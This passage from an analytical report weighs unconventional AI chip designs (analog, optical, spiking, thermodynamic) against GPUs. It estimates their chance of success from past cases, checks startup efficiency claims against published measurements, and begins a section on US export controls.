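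Untether AI, from Toronto, had better evidence for its claims than most. It spread memory among its processors, and the power measurements it submitted to MLPerf showed that its second chip could be much more efficient than an Nvidia GPU. But the published results covered only ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and customers wanted to run other models. xpu.pub's *Untethered* (2025) explains that the chip supported 64 gigabytes of external memory, too little for Llama 70B, a popular language model whose 70 billion weights take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Untether closed in June 2025, and AMD hired its engineers (confirmed by AMD in CRN's *AMD Acquires Team Behind AI Chip Startup Untether AI*).

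### What the successes have in common

GPUs are the largest success, though Nvidia built them for games, not neural networks. Google's TPUs succeeded first within Google. According to Epoch AI, Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs.

Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc from which manufacturers usually cut many chips. The latest version has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, according to VentureBeat. StorageNewsletter's *Cerebras Systems* (2026) reports that in 2026 Cerebras raised $6.4 billion in what the company called the largest semiconductor initial public offering ever, and announced a contract with OpenAI for 750 megawatts of computing, worth more than $20 billion. Cerebras is still small, though. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) puts its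 third-quarter revenue at $210.8 million, and Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was about 550 times as large. Cerebras has made sales, but it is too early to say whether it will take a lasting share of the market.

Groq said its inference chip used a tenth of the power of graphics cards, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and hired its founder (Ma, Kruppa and colleagues, *Why Nvidia Struck a $20 Billion Megadeal with Groq*). Three months later Nvidia presented the Groq 3. *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) describes it as a chip that assists Nvidia's Rubin GPUs by generating text after the prompt has been processed. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) calls it the first tangible result of the deal. Groq's investors did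 very well, but Groq's technology strengthened Nvidia, the company it had challenged.

| Attempt | Principle | Sales | Lasting share | Tenfold gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 neural machines of the 1990s | Mostly digital, some analog | Several | No | Rarely tested | Computer Architecture Today |
| TrueNorth | Digital, spiking | Not widely | No | Not in commercial use | The Next Platform |
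| Rain AI | Spiking, in-memory | None to OpenAI | No | No | The Information |
| Luminous's optical processor | Optical | No | No | No | The Next Platform |
| Lightmatter's optical processor | Optical | Company moved to interconnects | No | Open | Contrary Research |
| Graphcore | Digital | Yes | No | Claimed for some tasks | Alliance News |
| Untether AI | Digital, near-memory | Yes | No | Large gain on one network | xpu.pub |
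| GPUs | Digital | Yes | Yes | Nobody promised one | Epoch AI |
| TPUs | Digital | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2015 | Epoch AI |
| Cerebras | Digital, wafer-scale | Yes | Open | Open | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Groq | Digital | Yes | Open, now through Nvidia | Claimed | SiliconANGLE |

All four successes use digital arithmetic and conventional silicon manufacturing. Samsung makes the Groq 3 on a 4-nanometer process, for example. Each also had a large market or buyer: gamers paid for GPUs, Google used its own TPUs, OpenAI signed a deal with Cerebras, and Nvidia took over Groq's technology.

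Those features are not enough to ensure success, since Graphcore had them all, including an early contract with Microsoft. With only four successes, some of what they share may be coincidence, and most companies build digital chips anyway. Still, no analog, optical or spiking chip has yet taken a lasting share of AI computing.

### From cases to a probability

There are 20 closed cases: the 17 machines of the 1990s, TrueNorth, Rain, and Luminous's optical processor. Lightmatter is not counted because the company is still operating and could return to its processor. None of the 20 achieved a lasting share, but 20 failures don't justify giving the next attempt a zero probability of success.

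The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. It treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at the start and then updates on the cases. After s successes in n cases, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2) = (0 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5 percent

An upper bound shows how much the record leaves open. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

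p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

So a true success rate of almost 14 percent, or one in seven, would still produce 20 straight failures one time in 20.

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 percent and gives 0.5/21, or about 2.4 percent.

The chance that at least one challenger succeeds can be substantial even when each company's chance is low. If ten new challengers resemble the past 20, the rule of succession gives a probability of 10/31, or about 32 percent, that at least one will take a lasting share. An investor choosing one startup and a government worried about all of them can therefore draw very different conclusions from the same record.

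The choice of cases matters more than the choice of formula:

| Reference class | Lasting share | Rule of succession | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 cases above | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 14% |
| The same, with the 1990s machines as one case | 0 of 4 | 17% | 53% |
| Only TrueNorth, Rain and Luminous | 0 of 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Those three, Graphcore, Untether, and the chips of Google, Amazon and Huawei | 3 of 8 | 40% | 71% |

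The middle two estimates are high because the rule starts at 50 percent and three or four failures don't lower it very much. They reflect a lack of evidence more than any sign of success. The last estimate is high because it includes large companies that built digital accelerators, often for their own use. Epoch AI tracks chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei alongside those of Nvidia and AMD. The large companies' success is strong evidence that a rich company can compete with Nvidia, but it provides very little evidence about whether analog or optical computing works.

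The success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Several of the 1990s machines succeeded if sales are the only test. If the test is a performance gain, there is no reliable rate, because independent engineers rarely tested the machines on complete tasks. If success requires a large, lasting advantage, there is either no example or one, depending on whether the first TPU's brief lead counts.

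A starting estimate of about 5 to 20 percent seems defensible for the chance that a new analog, optical or spiking chip will win a lasting share. The estimate for a genuine break should be lower, because the chip must also deliver its promised gain and keep it.

### Objections to reasoning from past failures

The 20 cases are not independent. The 1990s machines all faced the same shortage of data, the same loss of interest in neural networks and the same rapid progress in ordinary processors. If those conditions made one machine fail, they probably made the others fail too, so the 17 failures provide much less information than 17 independent failures would. They still count as more than one case, because the companies chose different designs, customers and levels of precision.

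Some failures are also missing from the count, because companies publicize new chips but often close with little notice. The Information's account of Rain's end, for example, appeared in August 2026, 14 months after the layoffs. xpu.pub names Wave Computing and Intel among other failed suppliers of data-center AI chips, and many research projects never got far enough for anyone to list them. If the full record were 0 successes in 40 attempts, the rule of succession would give an estimate of 2.4 percent, with an upper bound of about 7 percent. Missing successes could raise the estimate, but a chip that did 1 percent of the world's AI computing would be hard to overlook.

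A more serious problem is that the market is now much larger. The makers of neural chips in the 1990s had few customers, which was one of the main reasons they failed. In May 2026 Epoch AI put capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, so even a tiny share of the market could pay for a new design. However, money lets a company finish its chip but doesn't ensure that customers will want it. Untether and Rain failed in 2025, in the middle of the boom, and Graphcore struggled despite raising hundreds of millions of dollars.

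Slower transistor scaling should also help challengers, because standard chips improve less with each new manufacturing process. Modha made much the same argument for TrueNorth in 2014, but accelerators then improved enormously by other means. Some of those gains can't be repeated, so the argument is stronger now than it was in 2014, though its record is a reason for caution.

Most recently, AI systems have begun to write software and help design chips. Software has been a barrier for almost every challenger; Gomez admitted that Luminous had "a fairly hard compiler problem to solve". In the data-center example in the previous section, rewriting a very large program doubled the fixed cost of a new chip from $500 million to $1 billion. If AI cut the cost of that rewrite by 90 percent, the fixed cost would be $550 million, and the company could break even on 45 percent fewer chips.

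Nvidia and Google can also use AI to design their next chips and tune their software, and they have more computing power, engineers and data from earlier designs than a startup does. They probably gain at least as much from AI in chip design as a startup would. Software may be different, because part of Nvidia's advantage is the huge body of code that already runs on its GPUs, and that code is less of an advantage if AI makes it easier to rewrite for other chips. AI could therefore make customers more willing to switch without improving any particular challenger's hardware.

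Nobody can calculate how much these changes matter, but readers can make their adjustments explicit. A chance of 1 in 22, or about 4.5 percent, means odds of 1 to 21. A reader who thinks the new conditions triple the odds would move to 3 to 21, or 12.5 percent. To reach an even chance, the conditions would have to multiply the original odds by 21, and supporting that would take much stronger evidence than a larger market and cheaper code.

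### Comparing devices before anyone sells them

A chip's commercial success depends on management, timing and luck as well as physics. Dmitri Nikonov and Ian Young of Intel tried to isolate the physics by calculating how well many proposed devices would work under the same assumptions. Their list came from a research program rather than from startups looking for money, so it is less likely to leave out failures.

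In *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, Nikonov and Young (2013) compared 13 proposed replacements for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips. Some used electrons that tunnel through a barrier, and others stored information in tiny magnets. For each device, they calculated the area, time and energy needed to add two 32-bit numbers. They assumed every device would work as intended, and then limited the heat to 10 watts per square centimeter.

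| Device | Energy per addition | Heat without the limit, W per cm² | Additions per second per cm² within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance CMOS | 2.48 fJ | 46.5 | 4.0 × 10^15 |
| Tunnel transistor made of two semiconductors | 0.59 fJ | 5.1 | 8.6 × 10^15 |
| Graphene tunnel transistor | 0.23 fJ | 0.8 | 3.6 × 10^15 |

Only the tunnel transistor made of two semiconductors did more computation than high-performance CMOS within the heat limit, about twice as much. Nikonov and Young did not expect their estimates to be accurate to better than a factor of 2, although they thought comparisons between devices might be more reliable.

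The challengers look better on energy alone. The graphene device would do almost as much work as CMOS within the limit and use about a tenth of the energy for each addition. Another tunnel transistor would save even more energy but would be much slower. So the physics did not rule out a tenfold energy saving in arithmetic. But the calculation left out leakage, long wires and the clock, and it did not cover analog or neuromorphic computing. Thirteen years after the calculation, mainstream accelerators still use CMOS.

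In *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits*, Nikonov and Young (2019) estimated that analog circuits would run a small image-recognition network on about a tenth of the energy of digital ones, and that devices that switch magnets with a voltage would cut energy use by roughly another factor of ten. They assumed that imperfect devices would not reduce accuracy, an assumption that favors analog designs.

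They then compared their method's predictions with published measurements of two real chips on a speech task. For Intel's spiking chip Loihi, the method predicted 6 microjoules per inference, but the measured figure was 770. For Movidius, a digital accelerator, it predicted 5.5 microjoules, but the measured figure was 1,500. The real chips used about 130 and 270 times as much energy as predicted. Loihi was about twice as efficient as Movidius, but Movidius was more than three times as fast.

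Nikonov and Young also used published specifications to estimate how a wider group of chips would run the image-recognition network. The spiking chips drew less power than the digital accelerators but took so much longer that they generally used more energy per inference. For instance, TrueNorth and the first TPU both used 28-nanometer silicon, but TrueNorth used 26 picojoules for each pulse at a synapse, while the TPU used about 3.5 for each multiply-accumulate operation. The comparison puts spiking chips at a disadvantage because a conventional image network gives them little opportunity to save energy when inputs are inactive.

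A predicted tenfold advantage is weak evidence of a real one, because the same prediction method can be wrong about a working chip's energy use by a factor of more than 100. These errors affect digital and spiking chips alike, so they don't show that unconventional designs are worse.

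## What current startups and research programs claim and what they have measured

In 2025 and 2026, companies and laboratories announced designs that they expect to do AI work with between a hundredth and a ten-billionth of today's energy. Most of these claims have not yet been confirmed or refuted, so the count of past attempts excludes them. To compare them, a reader needs to know what each design was compared with, the task, the size of the model, whether the result comes from a measured chip or a simulation, and whether the figure covers one array or a whole machine. IBM's speech chip is a useful standard because its designers published most of this information and estimated a 14-fold gain for a nearly complete system.

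### Unconventional AI's thousandfold goal

Unconventional AI, a startup in Mountain View, California, raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Naveen Rao, had earlier sold the chip company Nervana to Intel. KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* reports that the company aims to build chips 1,000 times as energy-efficient as current ones.

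The design computes with oscillators, circuits that repeat a cycle at a steady rate. Connected oscillators pull one another toward a common rhythm, which the Kuramoto model describes:

rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, meaning how far it has moved through its cycle, and ωᵢ is its natural rate. Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on oscillator i, and it serves as a weight does in a neural network. Two oscillators a quarter of a cycle apart pull on each other strongly, and the pull vanishes once they are in step.

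In June 2026 the company released Un-0, a set of image generators that work this way. According to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*, a large group of oscillators starts at random phases, and a smaller group starts at phases that stand for a category such as shoes or trains. The small group gradually pulls the others into a pattern. The system then records all the phases, and a decoder turns them into pixels.

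Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, describes six models with between 1,024 and 16,384 simulated oscillators; no oscillator chip was involved. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* called the thousandfold saving a theoretical projection. By late October Rao reported a first test chip and a second one close to completion, but he gave no efficiency measurements for either. The thousandfold figure predates the first chip and does not come from it.

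Un-0 shows that oscillators can, in principle, generate recognizable pictures. Image quality is usually scored by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. On small pictures in 10 categories, the score improved from 11.01 with 1,024 oscillators to 8.76 with 4,096. On the harder ImageNet set, it reached 6.74 with 16,384. The Next Web compared the results with Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator, but the company said more modestly that their quality overlaps with that of established families of generators when they first appeared. It added that conventional generators still produce better images and use their parameters more efficiently.

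The ImageNet pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, and a 1,024 by 1,024 picture has 256 times as many pixels. Larger pictures will probably need more oscillators, and the number of wires could grow faster than the number of oscillators. Linking each of 16,384 oscillators to every other would take about 134 million links. Long wires were already the expensive part of a chip in Mead's day.

The decoder also limits the saving. By the overall-gain formula, a thousandfold improvement is possible only if the decoder and everything else outside the oscillators use less than 0.1 percent of the energy of the generator they replace. A large reported saving can also apply to only a small part of a system. AIP's *Hybrid convolutional neural network yields energy-efficient approach with analog first layer* (2026) reports energy use thousands of times lower for a design in which oscillators replace only the first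 layer of an image-recognition network. If that layer had used a tenth of the network's energy, eliminating it would improve the whole network's energy efficiency only 1.1-fold.

Rao calls Un-0 the "hello world" of a new kind of computer, which is a fair description of a first demonstration. He also says AI tools have sped up the work. The company had expected to need three years for research and five years to reach a product. Anyone can check the image quality by downloading the trained models from Unconventional AI's *Un-0* page, but nobody outside the company can yet check the energy use.

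### Mythic's second attempt

Mythic has a longer track record, because it has sold analog chips for several years. Its chips do in-memory computing with weights stored as electric charge in flash cells. By May 2021 it had raised $165.2 million, according to Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Raises $70 Million in Series C Funding* (2021).

Mythic's *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (2022) describes a chip with 76 tiles and room for 80 million weights. Each tile combines an analog array with small digital processors and ordinary memory. Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Expands Product Lineup with New Scalable, Power-Efficient Analog Matrix Processor* reported that the chip performed up to 25 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on 3 watts, and that a card with 16 of them performed up to 400 TOPS on 75 watts. By these figures, the chip delivered 8.3 TOPS per watt and the card 5.3, so the card was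 more than a third less efficient.

Mythic ran out of money in late 2022. In March 2023 it raised $13 million, much less than it had raised before. In June 2024 it appointed Taner Ozcelik, who had founded Nvidia's automotive business, as chief executive (it lists both the funding and the appointment among its press releases). In December 2025 it raised another $125 million from investors that included Honda and the defense company Lockheed Martin. A month later it bought Videantis, a German designer of digital processors with chips in 30 million cars.

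Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* lists the M1, a chip for cameras and drones, and Vanguard, a chip due in 2027 that the company also wants to sell for language models. *Analog Era, Scaled Up* says Vanguard will combine an analog chip made on a 28-nanometer process with a digital chip made by TSMC at 5 nanometers. The analog chip has 30 million memory cells and 4,096 data converters.

Mythic (2025) made three large claims when it announced the new funding:

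- Its current architecture delivers 120 TOPS per watt, 100 times as much as the best GPUs, "including memory transfers".
- One MAC uses 17 femtojoules, a thousandth of what it uses on a GPU.
- Its chips can produce up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs when they run a language model with a trillion parameters.

The first two claims seem to rest on the same number. Engineers count a MAC as two operations, so 17 femtojoules per MAC is about 118 TOPS per watt. A GPU that is 100 times less efficient would use 1.7 picojoules per MAC, and one that is 1,000 times less efficient would use 17 picojoules, so the two ratios can't both describe the same operation on the same GPU. Oddly, Mythic associates the energy used by memory transfers with the smaller ratio, although those transfers should make the GPU look worse.

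If each multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) uses 17 femtojoules, a chip that delivers 118 TOPS per watt has no energy left for anything else. The figure of 120 TOPS per watt therefore probably describes the peak efficiency of the analog arrays, alone or with their converters. It is also ambitious for Mythic's intended precision. Steve Jurvetson, one of Mythic's investors, says the company can do an 8-bit multiplication and addition in a single transistor. Murmann's model of an array in 28-nanometer silicon gave 11 femtojoules per MAC at 6 bits and 78 at 8 bits. Murmann modeled a different kind of array, and flash cells may do better, but a claim to use less than a quarter of the energy in the 8-bit model needs published measurements.

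Mythic attributes the 750-fold figure to internal benchmarks. These must be projections, because Vanguard is not yet on sale and a trillion weights would fill about 33,000 of the chips if each cell of the analog part holds one weight. SiliconANGLE (2025) omitted "per watt" and reported the figure as 750 times as many tokens per second, which made a claim about energy into one about speed.

Mythic's supplier, Microchip, words the hundredfold claim more carefully. Microchip writes in *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) that Mythic's next chips "are targeted to be" up to 100 times as efficient as GPUs, whereas Mythic's home page presents the same factor as a result "at system level".

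### From a hundredfold to about ninefold

The hundredfold claim includes enough numbers to be adjusted step by step. If 120 TOPS per watt is 100 times the GPU's figure, the GPU delivers 1.2 TOPS per watt. That is about a fifth of the H100's listed peak of 5.65, a reasonable result for a GPU that is often idle while data arrives from memory. The calculation below keeps the 1.2 figure and changes three other things.

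| Adjustment | Change | Remaining gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic's headline | | 100 | The company's own figure, against an unnamed GPU |
| Compare with the GPUs of 2027, when Vanguard arrives | ÷ 2.0 | 51 | Measured trend of 40 percent a year, assumed to continue for two years |
| Run the GPU at 4 bits instead of 8 | ÷ 2 | 26 | Known effect on GPUs; the 8-bit starting point is an assumption |
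| Count the whole system instead of the arrays | ÷ 2.9 | 9 | Measured on IBM's speech chip, assumed to hold for Mythic's |

Halving the precision helps a GPU even when memory is the bottleneck, because each weight then takes half as long to read. The last step assumes that Mythic's complete system would keep 35 percent of its arrays' peak efficiency, as IBM's did. Mythic might keep more, because its digital chip will use a much newer process than its analog one. With no losses, the gain would be 26-fold.

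The ninefold gain would shrink to about fourfold if the GPU in a busy data center delivered half of the H100's listed peak instead of a fifth. Murmann's estimate for analog designs, 5- to 10-fold, lies in the middle of this range.

Ozcelik's own description of the problem implies a similar limit. He told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that analog arrays can handle 95 percent of the problem, and that Mythic needed a digital partner to handle the other 5 percent without losing the energy saving. If that 5 percent is a share of the energy and doesn't shrink, the overall gain can't exceed 20-fold, however little energy the multiplications use. With a thousandfold saving on the arithmetic, Mythic would reach a hundredfold overall gain only if it also cut the energy of the digital part about 5.5-fold, so buying Videantis looks sensible. But if the 5 percent is a share of the operations,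 it can use far more than 5 percent of the energy, as the analysis of SMART-AIMC found.

Mythic's main reply to such doubts is that GPUs waste 90 percent of their energy moving data, so its chips' advantage grows with the size of the network. This argument is fair when a GPU serves a single user. It is weaker for a busy data center, and for a model spread over thousands of analog chips, which also have to exchange data.

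### A chip for brain surfaces

*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, a peer-reviewed paper in Science by Cai, Tao and colleagues (2026), describes the Peking University chip that Chik reported on in July 2026. The paper reports that the chip reconstructed the folded surface of a brain from a scan between 50 and 478 times as fast as an Nvidia A100.

The method starts with a simple closed surface and deforms it gradually until it fits the scan. At each step, a small neural network computes how every point should move, and a solver moves the points, estimates the error and picks the size of the next step. Choosing the step size takes many rounds of calculation on a digital chip, so Cai's Peking team uses phase-change cells to do it instead. The conductance of these cells drifts, which is a nuisance in IBM's chips, but the team controls the drift so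 that the changing conductance represents the step size.

Maier (2026), in *Turning a Flaw into Feature*, gives times for the complete task that explain why the reported speedups range from 50 to 478. The chip needed 426 milliseconds when the solver tolerated an error of 10^-7 per step, and 3.8 milliseconds when it tolerated 10^-1. The GPU needed between 1.8 and 21 seconds, depending on the tolerance. Dividing 21 seconds by 426 milliseconds gives a speedup of about 49 at the most accurate setting, and dividing 1.8 seconds by 3.8 milliseconds gives about 474. The factor of 478 therefore seems to belong to the least accurate setting. Chik quoted the full range beside a reconstruction time of less than half a second, but that time goes with the lower number. Maier also warns about a figure of 5,089, which appears in an editorial summary but not in the paper's abstract.

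The factor of 478 in the comparison with the A100 is for time, not energy. The power figures compare the chip with other specialized chips for the same kind of calculation, which it beat by a factor of 12 to 25. The time for the whole task combines hardware measurements with a simulation of the rest of the system.

The A100 dates from 2020, but a newer GPU might not help much because the task is tiny. The largest weight matrix on the chip is 128 by 128, or 16,384 weights, and a calculation that small leaves most of even an A100 idle. The network's small size probably explains more of the 478 figure than the GPU's age does.

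The result is still important. The chip's arrays cover 0.28 square millimeters on an old 40-nanometer process, and surgeons could use a brain model that updates in real time. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) lists medical imaging, surgical navigation and brain-computer interfaces as applications, and makes no claim about language models. A headline that shortens the result to "478 times faster than an Nvidia GPU" is misleading.

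The headline of Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* says that a chip modeled on the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, solved problems with 10,000 times fewer calculations. The chip ignores routine signals and reacts only to unusual ones. In simulated tests on heartbeat recordings, it detected irregular beats with 98 percent accuracy and twice as fast as conventional AI systems. That gain in speed is far smaller than the cut in calculations, and the task is simple enough for a wristwatch.

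### Computing with light and with noise

A team led by Aydogan Ozcan at UCLA built an image generator that computes mostly with light and described it in Nature in 2025. A small digital network turns random noise into a pattern. A beam of light carries the pattern through a surface that bends the light to form a finished picture on a sensor. The surface replaces many layers of multiplication, and light crosses it almost instantly.

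Optics & Photonics News's *Photonics takes the energy out of AI* reports that the images are comparable to those of digital generators, and contrasts the single flash of light with the hundreds or thousands of steps a digital diffusion model takes. Current generators usually take only 20 to 50 steps, according to Live Science, so a saving calculated against 1,000 steps is 20 to 50 times too large for people who use them. The digital network, the light source and the sensor also need power, so each image would take some energy even if the optical part used none. The peer-reviewed result is good evidence that light can generate pictures, but it is little evidence about language models, which have to multiply numbers that change with every token.

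Thermodynamic computers compute with the thermal noise that other analog chips use energy to suppress. Their circuits fluctuate, and the answer is read from the pattern of the fluctuations. This suits image generators, which start from random numbers that they would otherwise have to compute.

The largest claimed energy saving comes from thermodynamic computing. Tom's Hardware's *Thermodynamic computing could slash energy use of AI image generation* covers work by Stephen Whitelam and Corneel Casert of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which suggests that a thermodynamic computer could generate images with a ten-billionth of the energy current tools use. Proponents admit that the technology is rudimentary and that building hardware to rival current image generators would be a huge task.

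A rough calculation shows that this figure is far below what a working system would use. If a conventional generator uses 10 joules per picture, a ten-billionth of that is 1 nanojoule. The converter in the SimSkip study used about 1.9 picojoules to produce one 8-bit number, so 1 nanojoule is enough for about 520 numbers. Even a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so reading it out with that converter would take about six times the energy allowed for the whole machine.

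Normal Computing has built a thermodynamic chip, the CN101. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency that funds the company, reports that Normal has raised more than $85 million, including $50 million in a round led by Samsung's investment fund. Faris Sbahi, the chief executive, says the CN101 proved that thermodynamic computing opens a new path, and that ARIA's support is speeding the company toward efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude in data centers. He thus describes those gains as a goal the company has yet to reach.

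### Euclyd's digital contrast

Euclyd, a Dutch startup founded in 2024, also promises a hundredfold gain, but with a programmable digital chip. It puts 16,384 small processors and a terabyte of fast memory into one package. The digital design avoids the problems of data converters and analog noise, and the company can target ordinary language models directly.

IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) reports that Euclyd's first chip, made by Samsung on an 8-nanometer process, ran a complete language model in the laboratory and used 4.1 picojoules per MAC. The article's opening credits the chip with a demonstrated hundredfold improvement, but that factor is Euclyd's estimate for a full rack, which it plans to produce in 2028. eeNews Europe's *Euclyd unveils CRAFTWERK exascale inference architecture* attributes the estimate to modeled performance on Meta's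 Llama 4 Maverick. An earlier IO+ article, *Euclyd is all in to free AI from its power problem*, gave the same figures as a projection before the first chip had shipped.

The estimate is hard to reconcile with the measurement. The rack should produce 7.68 million tokens per second on 125 kilowatts, or about 16 millijoules per token. Llama 4 Maverick uses some 17 billion of its weights for each token, so at 4.1 picojoules per MAC the arithmetic alone would take 70 millijoules. Euclyd expects less than 1 picojoule on a 2-nanometer process. At exactly 1 picojoule, the arithmetic would take 17 millijoules, slightly more than the whole rack should use per token, so the company needs to get well below 1 picojoule. It may do so with 4-bit numbers, since the 4.1 picojoules could be for more precise arithmetic or include energy for memory.

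Euclyd's efficiency ratio also depends on which systems its rack is compared with. If the rack is 100 times as efficient as its rivals, the rivals use about 1.6 joules per token. An H100 at its listed peak would use about 6 millijoules for the same arithmetic, so the rivals would have to run at less than 1 percent of the H100's peak efficiency. That can happen when a GPU answers a few users as fast as it can, but Euclyd's figure is for a rack that serves many users at once.

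Euclyd still has an advantage over the analog companies because its chip already runs the kind of model that customers want. An outsider could therefore settle the claim by measuring tokens per joule on a standard model. Four potential customers are discussing early deliveries in 2027 and 2028 and will presumably make that measurement.

### Language models on neuromorphic chips

IBM's NorthPole has produced the best language model results of any chip with neuromorphic roots. A server with 16 of the chips ran the 3-billion-parameter model from the first section at 28,356 tokens per second on 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token. Its 73-fold advantage over a lightly loaded H100 comes from this test.

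NorthPole used about 8 picojoules per MAC, while the H100's listed peak corresponds to 0.35. An H100 would therefore match NorthPole at about 4 or 5 percent of its peak efficiency, which a busy data center can reach. NorthPole's main strength is that it stays efficient while giving each user a token in less than a millisecond. It was built on a 12-nanometer process and compared with a GPU from a much newer generation, so the design has room to improve.

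In 2025, researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. They replaced matrix multiplications with simpler operations that suit Loihi's sparse pulses, and found that simplifying the model's number formats did not reduce its accuracy. In preliminary results, the model produced up to three times as many tokens per second as a transformer on a small GPU for portable devices, and used half the energy. Some of that gain comes from the model's new architecture, which might also run faster on a GPU.

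SpiNNaker2, a digital chip that the German company SpiNNcloud sells, ran a small language model in 2023. The model matched the accuracy of LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. Katti and colleagues list the chip at 4.6 trillion operations per second, and at 6.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Matching the peak speed of one H100 would take about 860 SpiNNaker2 chips. Together they would draw 620 watts, not counting the connections between them, compared with 700 watts for the H100.

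On language models, the energy gain ranges from 2-fold over a small GPU to 73-fold over a large, lightly loaded one, and the largest of these models has 3 billion parameters. Katti and colleagues also mention a proposal to imitate transformers with spikes and look-up tables, using a ten-thousandth of the computing resources. This proposal concerns an algorithm, and it would have to be demonstrated on a large model before we could conclude much about hardware from it. Katti and colleagues see robots, sensors and other small devices as the natural market for neuromorphic chips, because spiking networks are still hard to train and program.

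### Running a model and training one

Almost all of these claims concern inference. Mythic and Euclyd sell or plan inference chips, and NorthPole can only run inference. Unconventional AI wants to sell inference as a service. It trained Un-0 by simulating the oscillators on ordinary hardware.

Analog memory makes training especially difficult. The flash cells that Mythic has licensed survive 100,000 write cycles, according to Microchip. A long training run can update every weight several hundred thousand times, so the cells would wear out before training finished. Loihi and SpiNNaker support on-chip learning, but nobody has used either to train a model near the size of today's leading ones.

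A Chinese company, Anatrix, comes closest to a claim about training. Its AX100 chip solves matrix equations with an analog circuit that settles into the answer in less than 100 nanoseconds. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that in tests on two AI models, the company's method cut the resources needed to update the model's parameters by 92 percent and 56 percent. These savings apply only to the update. If the update took a third of the resources used in training, the total would fall by about 31 or 19 percent. Most developers of large models use training methods that avoid such equations because solving them takes a lot of computation, so a chip that solved them efficiently might make other methods attractive. So far, the evidence is the company's own report on two models, relayed by state media. Anatrix also says it can make the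 chip with mature production processes.

### Which claims hold up best

| Claim | Factor | Compared with | Task | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking University | 50 to 478, speed | A100 | Brain surfaces | Chip, plus simulation of the system |
| IBM NorthPole | 73, energy | H100 with one request | 3-billion-parameter language model | Working server |
| Loihi 2 | 2, energy | Small GPU | 370-million-parameter language model | Chip, preliminary results |
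| Mythic | 100, energy | Unnamed GPU | Inference in general | Older chips on sale, new one due in 2027 |
| Euclyd | 100, energy | "Leading alternatives" | Llama 4 Maverick | First chip, modeled rack |
| Unconventional AI | 1,000, energy | Current chips | Small images | Simulation, unmeasured test chip |
| Berkeley Lab | 10 billion, energy | Current image generators | Images | Proposal and early prototypes |

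The Peking University claim holds up best as stated, because it describes a specific task, went through peer review, and is a large improvement even at its lower figure. But it has almost no bearing on frontier AI. NorthPole's result matters more for frontier AI because IBM measured a working server running a transformer, though its advantage would be much smaller against a busy GPU.

Mythic and Euclyd are harder to rank. Mythic has years of experience with real analog chips, and a ninefold gain would save a lot of money for a company with a large electricity bill. But the chip behind its claims about language models isn't on sale, and its published improvement factors are inconsistent. Euclyd's measured figure to date is worse than an H100's listed peak, but its chip can run ordinary models and needs no new physics.

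The companies in this group with the least complete hardware, and so the least to measure, claim the largest savings. This is partly natural, because early estimates don't yet include the losses from converters, memory and wiring. The thousandfold goal may still be possible. Unconventional AI has enough money to build several generations of test chips, and if one of them kept even a fiftieth of the promised saving in a complete system, that 20-fold gain would beat the 14-fold gain that IBM estimated for speech.

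## Whether export controls and compute thresholds cover unconventional chips

A chip with a twentyfold saving would weaken compute governance only if existing rules did not cover it and regulators could not extend them. The most relevant rules are export controls and training thresholds. US export controls have named neural and optical machines for at least 25 years, although the claim that new chips will escape governance assumes that both kinds of rule depend on the arithmetic of ordinary digital processors.

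### Neural and optical computers on the control list

The Commerce Control List is the US catalog of goods, software and technology that may need an export license. Entries whose codes begin with 3A cover electronic components, and those that begin with 4A cover computers. In 2001, the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 3* included entry 3A001.a.9, which read in full "Neural network integrated circuits". The entry had no performance threshold, so it applied to slow neural chips as well as fast ones.

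In Category 4, the computer section of the same list, entry 4A004 covered systolic array, neural and optical computers at any speed. The performance limit for digital computers was 6,500 million theoretical operations per second, so a small neural computer could need a license when a faster digital one did not. Another entry covered hybrid computers, including those whose data converters had at least 32 channels, 14 bits of resolution and a rate of 200,000 conversions per second.

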